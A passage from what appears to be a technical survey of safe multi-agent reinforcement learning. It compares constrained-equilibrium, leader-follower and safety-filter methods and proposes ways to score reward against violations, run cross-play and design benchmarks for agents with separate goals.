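Later papers report better results with other methods. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* claims much higher rewards and fewer violations than existing methods on cooperative safety benchmarks. It also notes that MACPO's guarantee of steady improvement doesn't prove that it converges.

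The most relevant evidence for agents with separate goals comes from Wu and colleagues' 2026 touchdown game. They tested constrained policy optimisation, the single-agent method from which Gu and colleagues developed MACPO. It was the least safe method in the symmetric game, where ending the training episode at a violation gave both more wins and more safe games. This is only one game, and MACPO itself wasn't tested, but I would not expect a method to do well against rivals merely because it can keep a robot within a safety limit when different agents control its parts.

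### Methods that look for a constrained equilibrium

The strongest proofs for agents with separate rewards cover *potential games*. In such a game there is a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy, called the potential, with the property that whenever one agent changes its policy, its own expected reward changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$. The narrow passage is a potential game. With a collision penalty of $C$ for each robot, one possible potential is:

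| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 4 − C | 8 |
| **A yields** | 8 | 0 |

If B yields, A gains 8 by going instead of yielding (10 instead of 2), and the potential also rises by 8. If B goes, A loses $C + 4$ by going, and the potential falls by the same amount.

These proofs generally don't cover pure contests, such as pursuit. In a simple example, an evader and a pursuer each choose left or right, and if they choose the same side, the pursuer gains 10 and the evader loses 10. Switching away improves the evader's payoff by 10, and following improves the pursuer's by 10. After two switches each, they are back where they started, so a potential would have to rise by 40 and also return to its old value, which is impossible.

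It is also hard to tell whether a task with moving robots has a potential. Jordan and colleagues use a known sufficient condition, which requires, among other things, that the next state not depend on the current one. A robot's next position depends on where it is now, so the task fails this condition. It might still have a potential, but someone would have to prove it another way.

Alatur and colleagues find an equilibrium by letting agents change their policies one at a time. The agents start from a safe joint policy. In each round, every agent works out its best safe response to the others' current policies, and the agent with the most to gain switches to its response. The procedure stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount by switching. If the robots in the passage start by yielding and the collision budget is zero, one robot switches to going, and the other then has no safe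 way to improve.

The procedure can't cycle, because every switch raises the potential, which has an upper limit. With $n$ agents, episodes of $H$ steps, rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, it needs at most $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds. For two agents, six steps and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 240 rounds.

In this model, no agent may switch to a policy that breaks any constraint, including one on harm to another agent, so car A couldn't start cutting in if that took B over its limit. This solves the problem with the multipliers, but only because the model assumes that A respects B's limit.

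The procedure must also start from a safe policy. Alatur and colleagues warn that if intermediate policies exceed the limits, the procedure may get stuck at an unsafe policy that isn't an equilibrium.

They also show that finding the right multiplier may not be enough, because several joint policies can tie under it and a Lagrangian method could return any of them. This happens in a variant of their two-action example, even though the best reward with the ideal multiplier equals the best safe reward, so the earlier problem with fixed weights apparently doesn't arise. One of the tied policies is unsafe. In another, both agents choose at random with equal odds, which is safe and earns 3.25, but either agent could raise this to 3.5 within the limit by always choosing its second action.

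When the agents have to learn how the environment works, the proofs also assume that each agent can keep the common cost below the limit whatever the others do. That assumption seems very strong for physical tasks. If the cost counts every collision among three cars, two of them can crash into each other and the third can't prevent it.

The upper bounds on the amount of data needed also grow quickly with the length of an episode. Doubling the length multiplies them by 256 if the agents can sample any situation at will, and by 1,024 if they have to explore safely. A learner may need far less data than this, but the bounds are not very reassuring for a driving episode with hundreds of steps.

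The experiments by Alatur and colleagues are correspondingly small. In one, two agents cross a four-by-four grid in six steps and may collide with a probability of at most 0.1, a limit they end up reaching. This is a team task, because the agents maximise the sum of their rewards. In the other, eight agents have separate rewards, but they only choose among four options in two successive steps and have no bodies that could collide. In both experiments, the agents know in advance how the environment works.

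In Jordan and colleagues' method, all agents update at once instead of taking turns. If the measured cost is within the limit, an agent adjusts its policy to raise its own reward. Otherwise, it adjusts its policy to lower the cost. A safety margin and a pull towards the previous policy keep the changes small.

For this to work, every agent must be able to tell whether the constraint holds, so Jordan and colleagues assume that all agents have the same cost function. Their proof doesn't cover the case where only the harmed car incurs a cost, and they leave differing costs to future work. They also acknowledge that requiring every agent to run the same algorithm may amount to implicit coordination. By their bound, halving the tolerated error takes 128 times as much data. They simulate a small energy market and factories that pay a pollution tax, the latter with two, four or eight agents.

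Ding and colleagues treat two players with exactly opposed rewards. Over $T$ episodes, the players' regret (their shortfall from equilibrium play) and their total violation of the cost limit both grow at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. Running 100 times as many episodes therefore lowers the bound on the average violation per episode by a factor of ten. But costs are summed across episodes before they are compared with the limit, so a very safe episode can offset an unsafe one. This may be acceptable for a limit on fuel but not for crashes.

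The 2024 paper on generalised Nash equilibrium covers only cooperative games. Each agent learns a safety policy and a task policy. The method identifies the states from which the joint safety policy can keep the team safe forever. In those states, the agents take turns choosing the action with the highest shared reward among those that keep the team within them. In all other states, they follow the safety policy. The paper proves that, for finite state and action sets, this converges to a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own policy.

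The constraint applies at every time step, which is stricter than a limit on the average and probably closer to what people want from robots. However, a state counts as safe if the team can avoid violating the constraint when every agent switches to its safety policy. The two drones 3 metres apart in the hallway would count as safe by this definition, although neither is safe if the other keeps going.

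### Leaders and followers

Another way to settle who goes first is to build the order into the method. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng and Gu, 2024) makes one car the leader and the other the follower, each with its own reward and safety constraints. The follower picks its best safe action given what the leader does. The leader predicts this response and picks the action that is best for itself given that prediction.

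Suppose A leads at the doorway with zero budgets. If A goes, B's only safe response is to wait, and A gets 10. If A waits, B goes and A gets 8. So A goes, and the robots reach the "A first" equilibrium without having to find it by trial and error.

Zheng and Gu developed two algorithms. Constrained Stackelberg Q-learning is for cars with a short list of actions. It estimates the future reward and cost of each combination of actions and searches through all of them. With five actions per car, two cars have 25 combinations, but ten cars have almost 10 million. The other algorithm, CS-MADDPG, handles continuous actions such as steering angles. It trains a network for each car and feeds the leader's chosen action into the follower's network. The follower therefore needs to know the leader's action before choosing its own, which requires communication or a slight delay.

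They tested both algorithms on merges, roundabouts, intersections and racetracks in a driving benchmark they built. According to the paper, both earned more reward and were safer than MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and an earlier leader-follower method without constraints. The two cars have separate rewards and separate costs, which is unusually close to what a test of agents with different goals needs. But MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both assume a shared reward, and neither lets one agent see another's action before choosing its own. The advantage over them could come from the extra information as much as from the handling of safety.

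A good prediction of the follower can also make a leader more aggressive. If the benchmark penalizes only the harmed car, a leader that predicts the follower will brake can cut in without a penalty. If two cars that both trained as leaders meet at a junction, each expects the other to give way. A benchmark should include this pairing, as well as two followers, which may each wait for the other to act first.

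### Safety filters

The methods so far try to learn safe behaviour. A designer can add a safety filter to any of them to correct unsafe actions. *MAMPS*, by Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, uses a filter called *model-predictive shielding*, which follows the learned policy whenever it can guarantee safety and otherwise switches to a backup policy, such as braking to a stop.

To check an action, the shield simulates one step with that action, followed by the backup policy. If the simulated robots stay safe until they come to rest, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. As long as the backup policy can bring the robots safely to rest from their starting state, it can do so from every later state, because the shield allows only actions that pass this check.

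Zhang and colleagues found no violations in their tests with the shield, but the guarantee is only as reliable as the simulation, which has to include the other robots.

For the two drones in the hallway, a shield that assumes both will brake allows a gap of 2.5 metres. If the rival doesn't brake, the drones are too close after about 1.2 seconds, even though the shielded drone brakes throughout. A filter that requires the 4.5 metres needed if the rival doesn't brake is safe, but in a short hallway the drone might never be able to enter while a rival is at the other end.

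A filter designer can assume that the other agents will cooperate, predict what they will do, or plan for the worst case. Wu and colleagues planned for the worst case by training their filter against an adversary. Whatever the designer assumes, a benchmark should run the filtered agent against rivals that have the same filter and then against rivals that have none. The drop in safety between the two runs measures how much the filter relies on the rivals having it too.

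Filters have a different problem when constraints conflict. Suppose a drone has one drone ahead of it and another close behind. Its acceleration must be at most −0.4 metres per second squared to stay clear of the one ahead and at least −0.1 to stay clear of the one behind, so no acceleration satisfies both constraints. A common workaround is to allow small violations and minimise the sum of their squares. The drone then accelerates at −0.25 and violates each constraint by 0.15, which might bring it too close to both neighbours.

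Choi and colleagues first train the agents to avoid encounters among more than two aircraft, so that conflicts become rare. When several aircraft do get close, a filter corrects the actions of the pair that most urgently needs to change course. If the drone ahead is the more urgent threat, the drone in the example would brake at −0.4 and then deal with the one behind it.

This eliminated near-collisions in a test with eight drones, but it doesn't guarantee safety among three aircraft, because protecting one pair can put another at greater risk. The outer layer also depends on agents being willing to avoid crowds. A rival that gains by pushing into a gap has no reason to learn to do so, so anyone adapting the method to agents with separate goals should check how often three or more agents meet before attributing the result to the filter.

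### A first set of runs

For a new benchmark, I would start with independent PPO, the same learner with a few fixed penalties, and a Lagrangian version that counts each collision against both agents. These three need only small changes to the same code, and each agent can train on its own reward. A fourth method is independent PPO with a filter that stays on during training.

MACPO belongs mainly in the control run, where the agents share a reward and its guarantee is somewhat relevant. Anyone who also runs it with separate rewards needs to compute a separate reward advantage for each agent, and should note in the report that the proof of improvement no longer applies.

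Leader-follower learning suits scenes with two agents, such as the doorway. The turn-taking method of Alatur and colleagues is practical only on a small grid version of the task. If that version has a potential function, the researcher can use the method to compute an equilibrium and check whether the other learners get close to one before moving to a simulator whose equilibria are unknown.

All the learners should have the same observations, network sizes and number of training steps. They should also train against the same kinds of opponent, because practice against a varied league, as in the drone races, could improve a policy more than the choice of safety method does. If only one method is given its rival's next action, it's worth giving the others that information in an extra run.

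## Comparing methods on reward and violations together

One method can earn more reward than another and be much less safe. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* reports such a case from a simulated MetaDrive intersection with eight cars. The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which uses one network to pick the cars' actions one after another, earned an average reward of 500 with a safety rate of 76%. MAPPO earned 455 with a safety rate of 95%. Ranking the two methods overall therefore requires a rule for combining reward and safety.

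Researchers mostly compare methods in one of four ways. They rank methods by reward among those that meet the budget, plot the frontier of the best combinations of reward and safety, count safe successes, or compute a single weighted score. The published results used below to compare these rules come from team tasks, so they illustrate scoring but don't show how agents with separate goals behave.

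### One set of results with several winners

In the connected-navigation test of *SafeDiSTL*, four agents must pass through gaps in two rows of obstacles to reach a common destination while staying close enough to communicate. A violation is a break in communication, not a collision. An episode counts as a goal success if all four agents are inside the destination for all of the last 20 steps.

| Method | Reward | Goal success | Episodes without violation | Safe success |
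|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 130.4 | 51.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| MACPO | 90.3 | 11.9% | 31.3% | 4.4% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 114.1 | 53.0% | 56.6% | 32.8% |
| *SafeDiSTL* | 125.1 | 71.9% | 54.7% | 43.9% |
| Even-split variant | 39.6 | 12.6% | 90.4% | 12.0% |

The paper's own method divides the cost of a violation among the agents according to how strongly each agent's actions influenced it. The even-split variant, one of several the paper tests, divides the cost equally and adds to it at every unsafe step.

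Suppose a user ranks these five methods by reward but excludes any that has too many unsafe episodes. The winner depends on the limit.

| Unsafe episodes allowed | Winner |
|---|---|
| Any number | MAPPO |
| At most 50% | *SafeDiSTL* |
| At most 45% | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
| At most 10% | Even-split variant |

These limits are only illustrative, because the paper sets its training budget in a different unit. Each of the four looks reasonable but gives a different winner, and the fourth winner reaches its goal in only one episode in eight. A researcher who chooses the limit after seeing the results can therefore make almost any method win.

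A sharp limit also magnifies small differences. *SafeDiSTL* had violations in 45.3% of episodes, so it misses the 45% limit by about 0.3 percentage points, far less than the standard deviation of 8 points across its six training runs. Lagrangian methods are especially prone to this problem because they steer the average cost towards the budget, so even when they work well, their measured cost will often be slightly above it. One remedy is to train every method with a slightly smaller budget than the one used for ranking.

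A stricter version of this rule puts safety first and uses reward only to break ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains agents this way, minimising cost first and then maximising reward without increasing cost. Used for ranking, the rule would put the even-split variant first here and would favour methods trained to minimise cost over methods trained to stay within a budget. For example, a learner that incurs a cost of 20 on a budget of 25 has met its constraint, but it would rank below a robot that incurs less cost by never moving.

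### The frontier

A method is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other method has both higher reward and fewer violations. Of the five methods in the navigation test, only MACPO is off the frontier, because MAPPO-Lagrangian and SafeDiSTL both have higher reward and fewer violations. The frontier doesn't rank the other four methods.

The choice of performance measure can change which methods are on the Pareto frontier. MAPPO has the highest reward but only the third-highest goal success. The reward gives credit for each agent at the destination, whereas goal success requires all four to be there. Plotting goal success instead of reward removes MAPPO from the frontier, because MAPPO-Lagrangian reaches the goal slightly more often and is far safer.

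Most methods also have a setting that trades reward against safety, such as the budget or the size of the penalty. Varying this setting traces a curve for each method, and a published result is one point on that curve. Suppose method A earns a reward of 90 with 10 violations and method B earns 80 with 5. Both are on the frontier. If A earns only 70 when retrained to 5 violations, B is better at that level of safety. If B also earns 85 when retrained to 10 violations, A is better at that level, and the choice depends on how much risk the user accepts.

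*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) adjusts each method's safety threshold until all the methods are about equally safe, and then compares their rewards. Repeating this at two or three levels of safety would show whether the methods' reward-versus-safety curves cross.

### A single weighted score

A weighted score for MAT and MAPPO at the intersection could add $w$ points of reward for each percentage point of safety. MAT earns 45.5 more points of reward than MAPPO but is 18.8 percentage points less safe, so MAPPO scores higher when $w$ is above $45.5/18.8$, or about 2.4. The weight makes the trade-off explicit, but whoever uses the score has to justify the choice of $w$.

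Researchers often normalise reward and safety first, because the two have different units. A common way is to give the worst method in the comparison 0 and the best 1 on each measure. With equal weights, the score is

$$\tfrac12\,\frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}} + \tfrac12\,\frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}},$$

where $R$ is reward and $S$ is the safety rate. The ranking of two methods then depends on which other methods are in the comparison. The intersection results include CommFormer, which earned 399 with a safety rate of 10%, and a version of the paper's own method, Ex-IWoL, which earned 660 with 98%.

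| Methods compared | MAT's score | MAPPO's score |
|---|---|---|
| MAT and MAPPO only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With CommFormer added | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| With Ex-IWoL added instead | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| All six methods in the paper | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Adding CommFormer stretches the safety scale so far that the gap between 76% and 95% looks small, and MAT ranks first. Adding Ex-IWoL stretches the reward scale instead, and MAPPO ranks first. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of planning problems from operations research, warns that normalisation can shrink large differences in violations and favour methods with high reward. Fixed reference points avoid this problem. For example, 0 could be the reward of an agent that does nothing, and 1 the reward of an agent that is alone in the scene.

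Some methods on the frontier also never rank first on a weighted score, whatever the weight. In the navigation test, MAPPO-Lagrangian beats *SafeDiSTL* only if each percentage point of safety is worth more than 5.6 points of reward, but the even-split variant beats MAPPO-Lagrangian whenever a percentage point is worth more than 2.2. MAPPO-Lagrangian therefore ranks first at no weight, even though it ranks first under the 45% limit.

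*SafeOR-Gym* finds the methods on the frontier and compares them over a range of weights. It also checks whether any method solves the task reasonably well, defined as a reward within 35% of the optimum and a violation below 25. This check guards against declaring a winner when every method is poor. When agents have separate goals, there is usually no single optimum to measure against, but a designer can set a minimum reward for each agent.

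### Safe success

Safe success counts the episodes in which the agents reach the goal without a violation. It suits the even-split variant because it gives an agent no credit for staying safe by going nowhere. Of the two leading methods in the navigation test, MAPPO-Lagrangian avoided violations slightly more often than *SafeDiSTL* (in 56.6% of episodes against 54.7%) but had fewer safe successes (32.8% against 43.9%).

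The separate rates of success and safety don't determine how often a method achieves both in the same episode. In the paper's transport task with three obstacles, MAPPO-Lagrangian delivered the package more often than *SafeDiSTL* (17.1% of episodes against 13.1%) and avoided contact more often (21.2% against 17.4%). Yet it did both in only 2.2% of episodes, against 3.5% for *SafeDiSTL*. This gap is small relative to the variation between training runs, but it shows why a benchmark has to record both outcomes for each episode.

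The measure's main weakness is that it counts both an unsafe success and a safe failure as zero. In the transport task with one obstacle, MAPPO, which ignores safety, had a safe success rate of 8.8%, compared with 7.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. But MAPPO hit the obstacle in about 90% of runs, and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 67%. A user who cares about damage would probably prefer MAPPO-Lagrangian, or neither. Benchmarks should therefore report the violation rate alongside safe success.

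*SafeDiSTL* also reports *safe return*, which keeps the reward of a safe episode and replaces the reward of an unsafe one with zero. This gives partial credit for safe progress, but it can rank an unsafe episode above a safe one when rewards can be negative. For example, a robot that loses a point per step and arrives safely with a total of −30 scores worse than a robot that crashes and gets zero.

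When robots learn on real hardware, the ranking should also account for reward and violations during training. *CRAX* measures how quickly each method learns by the area under its reward curve. P3O, which adds a penalty to PPO, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks, but it also violated the constraints most during training on all but one task. A ranking by learning speed would favour P3O for robots trained in simulation, but it might destroy the most equipment if used to train real ones.

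### What separate goals add

All these rules assume one reward and one violation rate per method. When agents have separate goals, averaging over them can reverse the ranking of methods. The invented results below compare two methods on two cars, A and B, each with a cost budget of 0.6.

| | A's reward | B's reward | Total reward | A's cost | B's cost | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 12 | 3 | 15 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
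| Method Y | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When results are totaled or averaged across the cars, method X beats method Y on both reward and safety, so Y isn't on the Pareto frontier. But under X, car B exceeds its violation budget and earns less than half of what it would earn under Y. Car A may be gaining at B's expense. A benchmark should therefore report each agent's reward and violations, check each budget separately, and give the result for the worst-off agent.

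Researchers should find the worst-off agent's reward in each run and then average over runs, rather than averaging each agent's reward first. Suppose two robots meet in the narrow passage, where the robot that goes first gets 10 and the other gets 4. If each goes first in half the training runs, both average 7 across runs, even though one robot got only 4 in every run.

Rewards may also have different scales, as when one car has a longer trip than another. A simple adjustment compares each agent with two reference runs:

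$$\tilde J_i = \frac{J_i - J_i^{\text{still}}}{J_i^{\text{solo}} - J_i^{\text{still}}},$$

where $J_i$ is agent $i$'s average reward, $J_i^{\text{solo}}$ is its reward with nobody else in the scene, and $J_i^{\text{still}}$ is its reward when nobody moves. In the passage, these references are 10 and 2, so the robot that goes first scores 100% and the other scores 25%.

Safe success should also be counted separately for each agent. Suppose car A arrives in 95 of 100 episodes without touching anything, but in 20 of those 95, two cars crash behind it. Its safe success is 95% if only its own collisions count and 75% if any collision counts. Reporting both figures shows how often other cars crashed while A succeeded. Researchers can then use replays to test whether A caused those crashes.

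### Cross-play

Suppose a researcher trains many pairs of robots to go through the passage, one pair per run. In half the runs the robots learn that robot 1 goes first, and in the other half they learn that robot 2 does. In *self-play*, where each robot is tested with its partner from training, no pair collides. In *cross-play*, the researcher pairs robot 1 from one randomly chosen run with robot 2 from another.

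| | Robot 2 learned "1 first" | Robot 2 learned "2 first" |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 learned "1 first"** | Robot 1 passes, robot 2 waits | Collision |
| **Robot 1 learned "2 first"** | Deadlock | Robot 2 passes, robot 1 waits |

Each outcome is equally likely, so 25% of meetings end in a collision and another 25% in deadlock. With a collision penalty of 20, the average reward per robot falls from 7 in self-play to

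$$\tfrac12 \cdot 7 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot (-20) = -1.$$

Robots that use the mixed equilibrium each go with a probability of 25%, so they collide in 6.25% of meetings. Their average reward is 2.5, regardless of which training run their partner comes from. They rank last in self-play and first in cross-play. Racing drones that learned together had a similar problem when they met copies of one drone from their group.

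A benchmark should show cross-play results as a grid, with one row for each run that supplies robot 1 and one column for each run that supplies robot 2. If the runs produced different conventions, the collisions will form blocks in the grid, a pattern that an overall average would hide.

Robots that share a reward can learn in some training runs that robot 1 goes first and in others that robot 2 does. Random pairs of robots from these runs will collide just as often as robots with different goals, so bad cross-play results don't by themselves show that the agents' goals conflict. The shared-reward control therefore needs to be tested in cross-play too.

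### A full test protocol

Before training, the researcher should write down the budgets, the ranking rule and the minimum acceptable reward for each agent. The researcher then runs each method through the following tests, using the same scenes and starting positions throughout.

1. **Solo runs.** Put each agent in the scene alone. This gives its reference reward and shows how often it fails without any rival. If a robot hits the door frame in 5% of solo runs, the benchmark shouldn't attribute those collisions to conflicting goals.
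2. **Shared-reward control.** Retrain the agents on the sum of all rewards and costs, with the same network arrangement, and compare only if they succeed about as often as before.
3. **Self-play.** Test each agent with the partners from its own training run.
4. **Cross-play.** Pair agents from different runs of the same method, then from different methods. Every method should face the same set of partners.
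5. **Trained opponents.** Freeze each finished policy and train new opponents against it.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) applies a control similar to the second test to language-model agents that serve different users. It compares separate agents with a single agent that serves everyone. The separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four environments, although they shared resources such as budgets and calendars rather than a physical space.

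Comparing a method's collision rates across tests helps to explain why its agents collide. If the rate is higher in the control than in the solo runs, the likely causes are crowding or poor coordination. If it rises further in self-play with separate rewards, the agents' different goals are probably contributing. If it rises from self-play to cross-play, the partners have probably learned different conventions.

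The fifth test could follow *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023), which tests policies with no adversary, with an adversary that tries to make them unsafe, and with one that tries to lower their reward. These adversaries come from training the paper's own method, so they may miss weaknesses specific to other methods. A benchmark should instead train new adversaries against each policy. When agents have different goals, it should also add a third opponent that simply pursues its own reward, since agents are most likely to meet this kind.

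The results for the passage, again with a penalty of 20, show why all three are useful. Each cell gives the frozen robot's reward and the collision rate.

| Frozen policy | Opponent seeks its own reward | Opponent seeks collisions | Opponent lowers the robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes | 10, 0% | −20, 100% | −20, 100% |
| Always yields | 4, 0% | 2 or 4, 0% | 2, 0% |
| Goes 25% of the time | −2 to 4, 0–25% | −2, 25% | −2, 25% |

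The robot that always goes looks best against a selfish rival, who gives way, and worst against one that doesn't mind crashing. The range in the last row arises because the selfish opponent earns 2.5 whether it goes or yields. An opponent that seeks collisions can make almost any moving robot look unsafe, for instance by chasing it, so the designer should limit what this opponent may do, for example by banning collisions where the opponent is at fault. The designer should also give every policy's opponents the same amount of training. Even then, the result is only a lower bound on how badly the policy could do against an opponent.

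### Training runs and intervals

A training run's random seed fixes its initial network and random choices. Several seeds are necessary because two runs of one method can learn different policies. In the passage, if each run is equally likely to settle on either convention, the chance that all $K$ runs settle on the same one is $2^{1-K}$. That is 25% with three runs, 3% with six and 0.2% with ten. If all the runs do settle on the same convention, a researcher will find no cross-play collisions and may wrongly conclude that the robots can work with partners they didn't train with.

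Ten runs give 100 pairings, but the pairings aren't independent, because each run appears in many of them. If the runs happen to split eight to two, the measured collision rate is 16% instead of 25%, and running more episodes per pairing doesn't correct this. Confidence intervals for cross-play should therefore come from resampling whole runs, not episodes or pairings.

The "±" in results tables also means different things in different papers. *SafeDiSTL* gives one standard deviation across six runs, while the MetaDrive paper gives two standard deviations across four. Neither is a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two methods, but a reader can calculate one with Welch's method, which allows the two methods' results to vary by different amounts.

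| Comparison | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive: MAT's lead in reward | 45 | −170 to 260 |
| MetaDrive: MAPPO's lead in safety | 19 points | −9 to 47 |
| Navigation: MAPPO-Lagrangian's lead in episodes without violation | 2 points | −10 to 14 |
| Navigation: *SafeDiSTL*'s lead in safe success | 11 points | 2 to 20 |

Only the last interval excludes zero. MAT's runs varied so much that four are too few to show whether it earns more reward than MAPPO, or even whether it is less safe. Ten runs per method would be a reasonable minimum for a new benchmark. Four methods would then need 40 runs and 1,600 pairings for a two-robot scene, or 160,000 episodes at 100 per pairing. These episodes involve no learning, so they should take much less time than training in a fast simulator.
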